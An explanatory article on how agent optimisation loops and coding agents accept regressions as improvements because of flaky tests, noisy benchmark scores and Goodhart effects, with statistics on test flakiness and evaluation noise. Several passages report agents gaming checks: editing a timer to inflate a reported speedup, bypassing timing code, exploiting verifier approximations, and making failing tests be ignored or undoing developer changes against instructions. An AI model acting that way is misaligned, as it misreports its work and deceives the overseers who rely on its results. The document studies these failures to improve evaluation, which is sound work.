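# How Agents Accept Regressions as Progress When Tests Are Flaky, Metrics Noisy or Objectives Underspecified

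## The loop that proposes, scores and keeps changes

An automated optimiser is a program that improves software by trial and error. It proposes a change, runs the changed version, scores the result, and keeps the change if the score improved. In current systems, an agent proposes the changes. An agent is a large language model that can edit files, run commands and read their output without a person approving each step. Engineers use this loop to speed up code, tune the training of neural networks, rewrite prompts for other models, and search for mathematical constructions.

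The loops run unattended, often for a hundred rounds or more, so the score takes the place of a reviewer. If the score is unstable, or measures something other than what the engineer wanted, the loop will sometimes keep a *regression* and log it as an improvement. A regression, in the programmer's sense, is a change that makes the system worse at what the engineer cares about, whatever the score shows.

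### One cycle of autoresearch

The loop that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released as *autoresearch* (2026) has three main files. The first, train.py, holds a small language model and the code that trains it, and the agent may change anything in it, from the architecture to the batch size. The second, prepare.py, holds the data preparation and evaluation code and is labeled "do not modify". The third is a page of instructions that a human writes for the agent. Every training run lasts five minutes of wall-clock time, so that all edits are compared after equal training time. At that pace the agent runs about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night. The score is validation bits per byte, which is roughly how many bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text that it did not train on, so lower is better.

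Qu and Lu (2026), in *Bilevel Autoresearch*, set out one cycle step by step:

1. The agent reads the best version of train.py so far, along with a list of the settings it may edit.
2. It proposes new values for some of them and a one-sentence hypothesis about why they should help.
3. The loop applies the proposal to a working copy and trains for 300 seconds.
4. If the validation score is lower than the best so far, the working copy becomes the new best version. Otherwise the loop discards it.

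The edited working copy is the *candidate*, a proposed change that hasn't yet been accepted or rejected. The best version so far is the *incumbent*. The *verifier* is whatever evaluates the candidate, which here is the evaluation code but can also be a test suite or a model acting as a judge. The number it returns is the *signal*. The *true objective* is what the designer wants improved, whether or not anything measures it. Here that is presumably a better way to train language models in general, since a model trained for five minutes on one graphics card has little practical use. Step 4 is *greedy acceptance*, which means keeping the candidate whenever its score beats the incumbent's by any margin.

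Step 4 can go wrong in two ways. A *false acceptance* keeps work that is wrong or no better, and a *false rejection* throws away work that is right or better. A false rejection leaves the incumbent as it was, and the agent may come up with the same idea again, but a false acceptance makes the worse version the incumbent, and every later edit builds on it. False acceptances are also hard to spot afterwards. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a loop that commits each accepted edit to source control as the new "champion" and reverts everything else, so the project's main history contains only changes that scored as improvements.

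*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) credits the success of this pattern to a "scalar and unambiguous" signal, since validation loss either decreased or it did not. But training involves chance, so the loss can decrease even when the edit did not help. In Qu and Lu's experiments, repeated runs of the unmodified script scored anywhere from 1.094 to 1.114. The plain loop's average gain after 30 proposed edits was 0.009, less than half of that spread. The gain may still be real, since all three plain runs improved by similar amounts, but the lowest of 30 noisy readings will usually fall below the first even if no edit had any effect.

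### The same step in other systems

According to *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), prompt optimisers, self-modifying agents and program search "share one step". In this step, the loop scores several candidates and the incumbent on the same set of tasks, subtracts the incumbent's score from each candidate's, and commits the candidate with the largest difference if that difference is above zero. The tasks used to choose between candidates are the *selection set*. A *held-out set* consists of tasks that the loop never uses for selection, so it gives a better estimate of true performance.

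The prompt optimiser GEPA follows this outline but tests each new prompt on a few tasks before scoring it more widely (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, *GEPA*, 2025). A language model reads the record of what a prompt did on those tasks and writes a revised prompt, which GEPA runs on the same tasks. If the average score rises, the new prompt joins a pool and GEPA scores it on a larger validation set. At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the best validation average. SkillOpt, which edits a file of written instructions for a model, is stricter. It accepts an edit only if the selection score beats the best so far, according to *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026).

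Evolutionary program search keeps a population of programs instead of a single incumbent. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the user supplies a function that maps a program to one or more scores. The system samples a parent program from a database, prompts a language model for a modification, runs the user's function on the child, and stores the child with its scores. The search doesn't depend on any one keep-or-discard decision, but an undeserved high score still does damage because high-scoring programs become the parents of later ones.

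For a coding agent, the verifier is usually a test suite and the signal is pass or fail. *PerfAgent* (2026) describes an agent that speeds up code. After each round, its controller runs the tests that the latest edit could affect and returns any failures as feedback. This works as long as the tests give the same result on the same code, but a *flaky test* is one that can pass on one run and fail on another when the code hasn't changed.

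These loops base many decisions on one signal. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 scored attempts at each of ten machine-learning competitions from the benchmark MLE-bench, and 50 at each of 50 GPU programming problems. On each attempt, the agent could start afresh, or refine or debug the current solution. In *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that most such systems use a single score both to guide the search and to confirm its results. They cite an analysis of MLE-bench in which agents returned the solution that did best on validation data. Had the agents returned the solution that did best on the hidden test, they would have won medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often. Some of that gap is luck, because the solution with the highest test score may have scored well partly by chance.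 The rest comes from better solutions that the agents had already produced but that scored lower on validation data.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general principle in 1975, when he wrote about British monetary policy that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The better-known version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. An optimiser applies this kind of pressure, and it has access only to the signal, not to the true objective.

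*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure used as a proxy for a goal can stop tracking that goal. The software examples here are illustrative.

- *Regressional*: selecting for a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. Time twenty builds once each, and the fastest reading will belong to a build that is probably quick and probably also had a lucky run. (The resulting upward bias in the winner's score is the *winner's curse*.)
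- *Extremal*: selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Among ordinary programs the shorter one is often easier to read, but a program squeezed to the fewest possible characters is unreadable.
- *Causal*: the act of intervening on the proxy breaks its connection to the goal. Careful teams tend to have both reliable software and tests that execute most of their code, yet ordering an agent to raise the share of executed code can produce tests that run every line and check nothing.
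- *Adversarial*: an agent with goals of its own causes the breakdown. A coding agent that earns reward for passing tests can write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers.

The harm done by the regressional variant depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy. If the discrepancies follow a normal distribution, the effect is weak. If they have a power-law tail thicker than the goal's, the correlation with G turns negative among the top values of M, and optimizing M harder makes things worse. For example, a timer that is always a few percent off does limited damage, but if a timer returns almost zero once in a thousand runs, the top of the ranking will fill with mistimed runs.

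Researchers long treated the adversarial variant as a future problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) set it aside because the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate the proxy. Models can now do so, as the last case below shows.

### Three kinds of error, and one slow program

Manheim and Garrabrant's variants describe how the link between proxy and goal comes apart. Someone who has to repair a loop needs a different division, one that depends on what happens when the verifier scores the same candidate again. Split the discrepancy ξ in two:

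M = G + b + e

Here e changes with every run and averages zero, while b is the same each time. Averaging n independent scores shrinks the typical size of e in proportion to 1/√n but leaves b unchanged.

*Random error* is e. A *fixed gap* is a b that exists because the check never measured something that matters. An *exploitable error* is a b that the agent can raise by its actions, because it can find and reproduce what triggers a false acceptance. *Reward hacking* is getting a high signal in this way without doing the intended task.

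Suppose an edit meant to speed up a program instead raises its running time from 100 milliseconds to 102. The true objective is speed, so the edit is a regression, but three different verifiers can accept it.

Suppose first that the verifier is an unbiased but noisy timer whose readings have a standard deviation of 2 milliseconds. The loop times each version once and keeps the edit if its reading is lower. The difference between two readings has a standard deviation of about 2.8 milliseconds, so a program that is 2 milliseconds slower gets the lower reading about 24% of the time. Averaging nine readings for each version reduces that chance to 1.7%, and averaging 25 reduces it to about 0.02%.

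Noise of this size is common. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark for program optimisation, evaluated an unchanged program nine times and measured speeds between 0.982 and 1.0165 times its own baseline. This spread is the *noise floor*, and it can grow as the program improves. In the same test, the total running time of one optimised submission had a standard deviation of 14.5% of its mean, so a noise floor taken from the slow original would have been too low.

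Repeating a measurement helps only if the error changes randomly from one repeat to the next. Twenty-five readings taken back to back on a machine that is busy with something else all share the same disturbance. Similarly, running a prompt repeatedly on the same 16 questions doesn't reduce the error that comes from which questions were chosen. That error was random when the questions were chosen, but it stays the same in every later run.

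Suppose a loop's verifier is a test suite that checks only the program's output, and the loop merges any proposed optimisation that passes. It would accept the same edit every time, because the output is correct, and would do so even if the program took three seconds. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) built *FrontierRefactor*, a benchmark that asks agents to make existing code faster without changing its behaviour, and measured how often this happens. Of 1,080 agent runs, 208 (19.3%) produced code that passed every functional test but ran slower than the original. In one of these runs, an image parser became about thirty times slower. Another 237 runs passed the tests with a measured speedup too small to distinguish from timing noise. A verifier that ran only functional tests would have accepted all 445.

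A speed test could close this gap, but agents seldom supply one. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance problems that coding agents had fixed, found that only 11% of the fixes came with a performance test or benchmark. Some of those tests could not have caught the problem. One allowed 100 milliseconds for a call that took about 41 microseconds before the fix, so it passed on the old code too.

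In the last version of the example, the verifier is again a timer, but the agent can edit the timer's code. The agent leaves the program at 102 milliseconds and changes the timer to return 50. Repeating the measurement doesn't reveal the error, because a second reading also gives 50, and so does the average of a thousand, with a very small margin of error. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) describes a case like this, in which an agent asked to make a program four times faster reported a speedup of 5.1 times, of which 4.7 came from changes to the benchmark. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), which scores agents on code for graphics processors, also records submissions that bypassed the timing mechanism.

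An agent can exploit errors in a verifier even when it can't edit the verifier. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports a "cheating phenomenon" that arose when AlphaEvolve was used on 67 mathematical problems. Some verifiers had to confirm that a condition held everywhere, such as a function staying positive, but they checked it with a discrete approximation. The search found solutions that exploited the approximation. An agent is more likely to find such a gap if it searches more or gets feedback showing which flawed attempts passed.

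## Flaky tests: why the same code passes and fails

When the verifier is a test suite, random error shows up as flakiness. A test's result depends on the code, but it can also depend on which of two threads runs first, what earlier tests left on the disk, the time of day, or how busy the machine is. If those conditions change between runs, the same code can pass in one run and fail in the next.

Luo, Hariri and colleagues drew up the first broad taxonomy of the causes of flaky tests in *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests* (2014). They searched the Apache Software Foundation's projects for commit messages containing "intermit" or "flak", studied 201 likely fixes from 51 projects, and identified the cause in 161 of them.

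### The main causes

The largest group, 74 of the 161, consisted of tests that didn't wait properly for *asynchronous work*, which runs in the background while the test carries on. One test in the database HBase started a server, paused, and then checked that the server was up:

```java
Thread.sleep(2000);                  // two seconds
assertTrue(firstServer.isOnline());
```

The test pauses for two seconds, so it passes if the server responds within that time and fails if the network or the operating system delays the response any longer. The developers replaced the pause with a call that waits up to three minutes for the server's response.

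*Concurrency* accounted for another 32. Two threads use the same data, and the result depends on how their steps interleave. Suppose two threads each run this line once:

```python
total = total + 1
```

Two threads each read `total`, add one and write the result back. If `total` starts at 5 and both threads read it before either writes, it ends at 6, and a test that checks for 7 fails. This ordering may occur only once in thousands of runs.

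In 19 cases the outcome depended on *test order*:

```python
def test_change_currency():
    settings["currency"] = "EUR"

def test_price_label():
    assert price_label(5) == "$5"
```

The second test passes on its own but fails if the first has already run in the same process. A test can also fail because another test has not run yet. In the data-processing system Hadoop, several tests read a file that another test was supposed to write, so they failed whenever the test runner started with one of them.

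More than half of these order-dependent tests interfered with each other through shared state outside the program, such as a file or a network port. If two tests both call `open("/tmp/report.csv", "w")` and run at the same time, either one may read back the other's output. In a project called Archiva, the code left a file open until Java's garbage collector next ran, so a test that needed the same file passed or failed depending on whether the collector had run.

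The *network* caused ten cases. A check like `assert fetch(RATES_URL).status == 200` fails when the remote service is down, regardless of what the agent edited. *Time* caused five. For example, `assert make_report().date == date.today()` fails if midnight falls between the two calls. *Randomness* caused four, including a test that failed only when a randomly generated byte was 0, about once in 256 runs.

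*Limits on processor and memory* make several of these problems worse, because a slow machine stretches every delay. Silva, Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Computational Resources on Flaky Tests*, ran the test suites of 52 projects 300 times under each of a range of resource limits. One test was for a library that runs JavaScript inside a Java program and stops it if it uses too much processor time:

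```java
sandbox.setMaxCPUTime(100);          // milliseconds
sandbox.eval("function callMe() { return 42; };");
```

On a machine with four processor cores and 16 GiB of memory, this test failed twice in 300 runs. It failed 80 times with a tenth of a core, and 18 times with four cores but only 0.5 GiB of memory. Across all the projects, 46.5% of the flaky tests had failure rates that changed significantly with the resources available. An agent loop that tests several candidates at once on one machine can easily create this kind of shortage.

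Newer studies find the same causes in different proportions. In *A Preliminary Study of Fixed Flaky Tests in Rust Projects on GitHub* (2025), asynchronous waits were again the most common cause, at 34% of 53 tests, followed by concurrency at 25%. In Python, a study by Gruber and colleagues attributed 59% of flaky tests to test order, as summarised in *Flaky Test Sanitisation via On-the-Fly Assumption Inference for Tests with Network Dependencies* (2022). *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System* (Berndt, Bach and Baltes, 2026) examined 559 reports of fixed flaky tests in SAP HANA, a commercial database. Concurrency was the most common cause at 23%, while tests that ran past a time limit made up 16% and asynchronous waits 9%. Three language models labelled the reports, and many reports fitted more than one category, so small differences between these percentages don't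 mean much.

Most flaky tests fail rarely, which makes them hard to find in advance. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) describes running the test suite of a quantum computing library 10,000 times for each release. Few of the flaky tests failed in more than 10% of runs. Thirty runs have a 99% chance of exposing a test that fails 15% of the time, but only a 3% chance of exposing one that fails 0.1% of the time.

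### How common flaky results are

The most quoted figures come from *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016), which reports that about 1.5% of all Google's test runs gave a flaky result and almost 16% of its tests had some flakiness.

In the same post, Micco reports on Google's continuous integration (CI) system, which builds and tests code automatically. When a passing test started to fail after a change had entered the main codebase, a flaky test was involved about 84% of the time. The figure excludes failures before submission and repeated failures of a test that is already broken. It isn't quite the share of false alarms, since a flaky test can also start failing because of a real bug. The commentary *Flaky Tests Poison Agent Loops Faster Than They Ever Hurt Humans*, on tianpan.co, misquotes the figure as the share of retried test failures that turned out to be flakiness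 and not genuine regressions.

A second Google figure shows how much the denominator matters. Micco told Luo and colleagues that Google's test system had averaged 1.6 million test failures a day over 15 months, and that flaky tests caused 73,000 of them, or 4.56%. Both this percentage and the earlier figure can be right, because a test that is really broken may fail hundreds of times before someone repairs it but goes from passing to failing only once. A flaky test adds another pass-to-fail transition every time it recovers and fails again.

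Recent public figures show more about how much computing time flaky tests use than about how often they occur. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (Gültekin, Berndt and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAP spends 500 hours of computing a day on rerunning flaky failures before changes enter the main branch of SAP HANA. For the open-source cloud platform OpenStack, *Rechecking Recheck Requests in Continuous Integration* (2025) cites an estimate that careless requests to rerun tests had wasted up to 187.4 years of computing. Google's newest figures come from *Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026), which describes FlowAgent, an agent that repairs failing tests. FlowAgent's filters discarded 70% of about 2.57 million changes with failing tests since October 2025 before the agent attempted a repair. Known flakiness is one reason for discarding a change, but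 the paper doesn't break the total down by reason.

### What retries fix and what they hide

Even very low failure rates add up across a large suite. Micco said that an average Google project has roughly 1,000 tests. If each test fails spuriously 0.1% of the time and the failures are independent, the chance that every test passes is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or 37%. The other 63% of runs fail even though nothing is wrong with the code.

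The usual remedy is to retry the test. Google let engineers mark a test as flaky, and then reported a failure only if the test failed three times in a row. The chance that one of these tests spuriously fails three times in a row is one in a billion, so a suite of 1,000 would report a false failure about once in a million runs.

The rule can miss a failure that is real but intermittent. Suppose an edit introduces a race condition, and a test that used to pass every time now fails 40% of the time. The probability of three failures in a row is 0.4³, or 6.4%, so the regression passes 93.6% of the time.

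| How often the test fails | Passes a single run | Passes with up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.9999999% |
| 40% | 60% | 93.6% |
| 90% | 10% | 27.1% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Retrying failed tests reduces false rejections but increases false acceptances. In 2014, Google's system reran a failing test ten times and labelled it flaky if any rerun passed. Under that rule, a test that fails 90% of the time would still be labelled flaky after 65% of its initial failures. The regressions that get through are the intermittent ones, which are also the hardest to debug later.

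These regressions are fairly common. About a quarter of the fixes that Luo and colleagues examined changed the code under test and not just the test, and 94% of those fixes repaired a real bug. Google (2016) told a reader of Micco's post that it kept no accurate count of how often flaky tests were masking bugs, so it didn't know how many its own retries were hiding.

These calculations assume that attempts are independent, but quick retries on an overloaded machine can be affected by the same disturbance, just as back-to-back timings are. Tests can also fail together; about a fifth of the SAP HANA reports concerned more than one test. When failures cluster, fewer runs fail than the calculations predict, but immediate retries also help less.

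### How an agent can misread the result

Suppose an agent runs the same 1,000 tests without retries, and one in five of its edits breaks something. About 71% of runs will fail, but the edit will have broken something in only 28% of those, so an agent that blames its latest edit for each failure will usually be wrong.

The agent can revert the edit, which throws away correct work, or keep it and look for a fault elsewhere, "repairing" code that was never broken. The next run has a 37% chance of passing regardless of what the agent changed, and there is a 75% chance that at least one of the next three runs will pass. When one does, the agent is likely to credit its most recent edit. A longer timeout or an unnecessary check then becomes part of the incumbent, and the agent logs it as the fix.

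The agent can also recreate the retry rule when no one has written one. If it responds to every failure with a small edit and another run, a regression that makes a test fail 40% of the time has a 60% chance of being accepted on each attempt.

How often agents behave this way is not well documented. The tianpan.co piece calls the unnecessary repair a "phantom fix" and the abandoned correct change a "false revert". It describes both convincingly but offers no logs or counts of either. Similar cases are documented for FlowAgent, which skips tests that Google already knows to be flaky and publishes a fix only after the tests pass. Even so, Ziftci and colleagues found fixes that made the test framework ignore the failing test, or that wrapped the check in code that discarded its error. Others undid the developer's change. The agent sometimes did this although its instructions prohibited it. These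 were mostly responses to failures that Google had no reason to think flaky, so they show what an agent may do when a test fails, but not how it handles a spurious failure.

In *The Test Suite Was the Incident*, a developer describes a second case, a social app for which AI agents wrote almost all the features and tests. In one night, 49 of 168 CI runs failed. Many of the tests shared one fictional user. When an agent signed that user up for a concert to suit one test, another test, which checked that the concert had exactly one attendee, began to fail on unrelated changes. Agents investigated each failure separately and patched the symptom, and the next change failed for the same underlying reason. The developer estimates that this used about two million tokens. Strictly speaking, these tests weren't flaky, since they failed every time until someone corrected the shared data. But their failures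 were misleading in the same way as flaky ones, because the edit under test hadn't caused them.

A test's source code often doesn't contain enough information to show whether the test is flaky. *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (Berndt, Kessel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three language models could identify flaky tests from their source code. On one of the two benchmarks, the best combination of model and prompt scored 0.27 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Current models are much stronger, but human reviewers also found that the code often lacked the necessary information, and a stronger model wouldn't fix that. Logs help only somewhat. Gültekin and colleagues collected 86 tests that had both passed and failed on the same version of the code, and the test code and log together revealed a cause for 42% of them.

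An agent can get better evidence by running the failing test on the code as it was before the edit. If the test fails there too, the edit isn't the cause, but a single pass proves little when the test fails only occasionally. *SafeRevert*, a paper from Google, examines how much evidence a CI system needs before it reverts a change without human approval, and tests its answer on 25,137 changes that had broken something.

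### Tests written by agents

Agents increasingly write the tests as well as the code, so their own tests may add to the problem. Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Test Presence*, compared 179,732 test files from agents' pull requests with 24,941 from people's, and reported flakiness "candidate rates" of 0.435 for agents and 0.301 for humans. (The paper's abstract gives 0.41 for agents, from a random subset the same size as the human group.)

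The researchers identified candidate flaky tests using static analysis, which examines code without running it. They flagged tests containing calls often associated with flakiness, such as `time.sleep`, `random.random` and `open`, so a candidate may not be flaky. For example, a test that writes to its own temporary file and then deletes it gets flagged even if it never fails. They planned to run 1,000 candidates from each group 100 times to see which were flaky, but the paper reports no results from that step.

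It's also unclear what the rate measures, because the paper defines it once as the percentage of tests flagged and once as the number of flagged calls in a file. The second definition fits the data better, since the separate categories for agents add up to only about 11%. If so, part of the gap may arise only because the agents' files contain more test code. The analysis recognised assertions in 16% of them, against 7% of the human files. The breakdown by type is more informative. Agents' tests more often used random values or the current time (5.2% against 3.1%) and accessed files (4.6% against 3.5%), while people's tests more often contained fixed waits.

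Actually running the tests gives much lower numbers. Berndt, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests*, had two language models extend the existing test files of four database systems and ran each new test 30 times. In every combination of model and database, fewer than 1% of the passing tests were flaky. The most common fault, in 72 of the 115 flaky tests, was relying on the order of rows from a query that didn't specify one:

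```sql
SELECT name FROM users;   -- no ORDER BY
```

The true rate is probably higher. Thirty runs miss tests that fail rarely, and the tests ran in isolated containers, which suppresses failures caused by interference between tests or overloaded machines. Both models date from 2024, so current agents may do better or worse.

The study also checked whether models copy flakiness from the tests they see. The researchers gave existing tests a check that failed at random half the time, then asked the models to write more tests in the same file. The random check reappeared in two-thirds of the new tests for SAP HANA and half of those for MySQL. An agent that extends a flaky test file can therefore make the verifier noisier for every later edit.

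## Noise in benchmark scores and performance measurements

Randomness makes a flaky test pass or fail when it shouldn't. Numerical scores, such as the share of tasks an agent solves or the time a program takes, also vary from run to run, usually for several reasons at once. Each source of variation needs a different measurement.

| Source of variation | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the benchmark | Calculate it from the per-task results, since reruns don't reveal it |
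| The model's random choice of words | Run the same model on the same tasks several times |
| Batching on the server that runs the model | Turn off random sampling, then compare requests sent together with requests sent one at a time |
| The random seed used in training | Train again with a new seed and nothing else changed |
| Hardware and resource limits | Rerun under different limits or on another machine |
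| Timing jitter | Time the same program repeatedly |

### The standard error of a pass rate

Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks. On a different 100 tasks of the same kind, or on a second attempt at these, it might have solved 45 or 55. The *standard error* is the typical size of this discrepancy. If the agent attempts each of N independent tasks once and solves a share p of them, then

SE(p) = √(p(1 − p) / N)

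For a pass rate of 50%, the standard error is 5.0 percentage points on 100 tasks and 2.2 on 500. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so for a score of 50% on 100 tasks it runs from roughly 40% to 60%. The research group Epoch AI ran one model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, with various prompts and settings. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

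An optimiser needs the standard error of the difference between two versions. Both versions usually attempt the same tasks, and tasks that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other, so a *paired* calculation, which compares them task by task, is more precise. If only the candidate solves b of the tasks, and only the incumbent solves c of them, then

difference = (b − c) / N

SE(difference) = √(b + c − (b − c)² / N) / N

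Say the incumbent solves 50% of the tasks and the candidate 56%, because the candidate gains 14% of the tasks and loses 8%.

| | 100 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the incumbent's score | 5.0 points | 2.2 points |
| Standard error of the difference, if each version had its own tasks | 7.0 points | 3.2 points |
| Standard error of the difference, paired | 4.7 points | 2.1 points |
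| 6-point gain divided by the paired standard error | 1.3 | 2.9 |

By convention, a difference is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The 6-point gain is clearly significant on 500 tasks but could easily be due to chance on 100. Without pairing, it would narrowly miss the threshold even on 500 tasks.

These formulas are standard statistics, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) set out for language models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the paired standard error is about the same as the standard error of one model's score.

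The formulas assume that the N results are independent. Five attempts at each of 100 tasks give 500 results, but these are not independent, because an agent that fails a task once will usually fail it on the other attempts too. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a Python library for these calculations, a standard error that accounts for such grouping can be more than three times as large as one that assumes independence.

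Wang separates the error that comes from the tasks from the error that comes from the model's answers. If the agent attempts each task K times, the variance of its average score (the square of the standard error) is

(V_task + V_answer / K) / N

Here V_task measures how much the tasks differ in difficulty for this agent, and V_answer measures how much its results vary between attempts at the same task. Extra attempts reduce only the V_answer part. However, when a loop compares two close variants of one agent, most of V_task cancels out because both variants struggle with the same tasks. In one pair of training runs that Wang examined, the standard error due to the choice of tasks was about a sixth of that due to variation in the answers. In that case, the smallest difference detectable by averaging 36 attempts per task would be about a quarter of the smallest detectable with one attempt per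 task.

### Running the same agent again

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much coding agents vary between runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent resolves a reported issue in a real codebase and unit tests check the result. The study combined three models with two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and returns the results) and two settings of *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model picks each word. It ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

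Across ten runs of the same combination of model and scaffold, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. This range grows with the number of runs, so the standard deviation is a better measure of noise. It ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. With one of the scaffolds, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average run. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so it had mixed results on more than a third of the tasks.

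That model's scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across the ten runs, while the formula above gives a standard error of 2.1 points for a score of 34.4% on 500 tasks. The standard deviation is smaller because it excludes the error from the choice of tasks, which was the same in every run. That error is √(2.1² − 1.5²), or about 1.5 points, so an estimate of uncertainty based only on reruns would leave out about half of the variance.

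If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs, each version needs about nine runs for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2 points. A gain of 1 point takes 36 runs, because halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed. Stronger agents' scores vary less, because p(1 − p) shrinks as the score p approaches 100%, but the remaining gains also get smaller.

Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce the spread in these experiments, even though the model then always chooses its most probable next token (a word or part of a word), which should make every run identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) traces differences between runs at temperature 0 mainly to batching. A server processes many users' requests together, and the batch size can change the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order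 matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model chooses. In the paper's test, 1,000 identical requests at temperature 0 produced 80 different completions. With arithmetic that gives the same result for any batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

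A small difference in an agent's output can change whether it solves the task. Bjarnason and colleagues show two runs at temperature 0 on a task from the web framework Django. The outputs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the agent relied on an assumption about which file to look in and inserted the new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

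### Training seeds

If the candidates are ways of training a model, as in autoresearch, the score also depends on the random seed, which sets the new weights' starting values and often the order of the training data. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained models to reason in Greek and spent several weeks building new datasets to improve the models' accuracy. Then they trained one configuration three times with different seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That 7.7-point range was larger than any effect they had measured from changing the data or recipe, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

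Detecting the largest effect, 6.3 points, would have required about 11 training runs per version, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would have required about 40. Even these numbers are rough, because the standard deviation of 4.4 points was estimated from only three runs and had a 95% confidence interval of 2.3 to 27.7.

Seed noise also differs greatly from one set-up to another. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) describes 26 five-minute training runs with a version of autoresearch on a Mac mini. The validation score had a standard deviation of 0.038 bits per byte, nearly twice the full range that Qu and Lu saw between repeated runs of their unmodified script. Large effects were still visible, since halving the model's depth setting changed the score by about nine times the noise. In *LoopTitan* (2026), which compares language-model architectures, the standard deviation was only 0.0013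 with the training algorithm AdamW and 0.0006 with another, Muon. An engineer therefore can't assume that the noise level from somebody else's experiment, or even from the same model trained with a different algorithm, applies to their own.

### Memory limits and other infrastructure

A model's score on an agent benchmark depends partly on the computer it is given to work on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks that each come with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic had noticed that its scores didn't match the public leaderboard. Its system enforced the recommended amounts as hard limits and killed any task environment that exceeded them, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief overruns.

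Anthropic's engineers ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks in six configurations, from strict resource limits to no limits. Infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of attempts under strict limits, 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limits.

Raising the limit to three times the recommended resources didn't change scores significantly, because most of the attempts that the system had been killing would have failed anyway. Going from there to no cap lowered the error rate by only 1.6 points but raised the score by almost 4, because the extra memory allowed approaches that had been impossible before. On one statistics task, for example, some models began by installing large data-science packages, and under tight limits they ran out of memory before writing any of their solution. The loosest configuration scored 6 points higher than the strictest,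 a gap that chance would produce less than 1% of the time.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Across 227 problems with ten attempts each, increasing the memory fivefold raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, but didn't measure by how much. It recommends being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the configurations are known to match.

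Only part of this variation is random. A brief spike in memory use may or may not kill a given attempt, but a larger machine helps on every run. If a loop scores the incumbent on an idle machine and then scores ten candidates at once on the same machine, it puts every candidate at a disadvantage. The company that hosts a model can also lower its scores. Epoch AI found that some hosts did so by returning errors or cutting answers short.

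### Timing a program

Measurements of speed can be noisier still. *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* (Shypula, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) reports a test on 500 pairs of programs in which the "slow" and "fast" versions were identical. The ratio of their times should have been 1, but the measurements included apparent speedups of 1.91 times. The researchers switched to a simulated processor, which gives the same time on every run, though a speedup on a simulated processor may not carry over to a real one.

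In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained models to write faster code and ranked each program's speed against human solutions to the same problem. When they timed unchanged code again on the machines that were also running the training, its rank moved by 41.2 percentile points on average, nearly as much as the 47 points that separated strong solutions from weak ones under better conditions.

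The original tests took 0.088 seconds on average, so a delay of a few hundredths of a second could hide a real difference. The researchers therefore generated larger inputs that took longer to process. They also moved the timing to a separate cluster that isolated each program from other work. The rank then moved by only about 3 points between repeated measurements.

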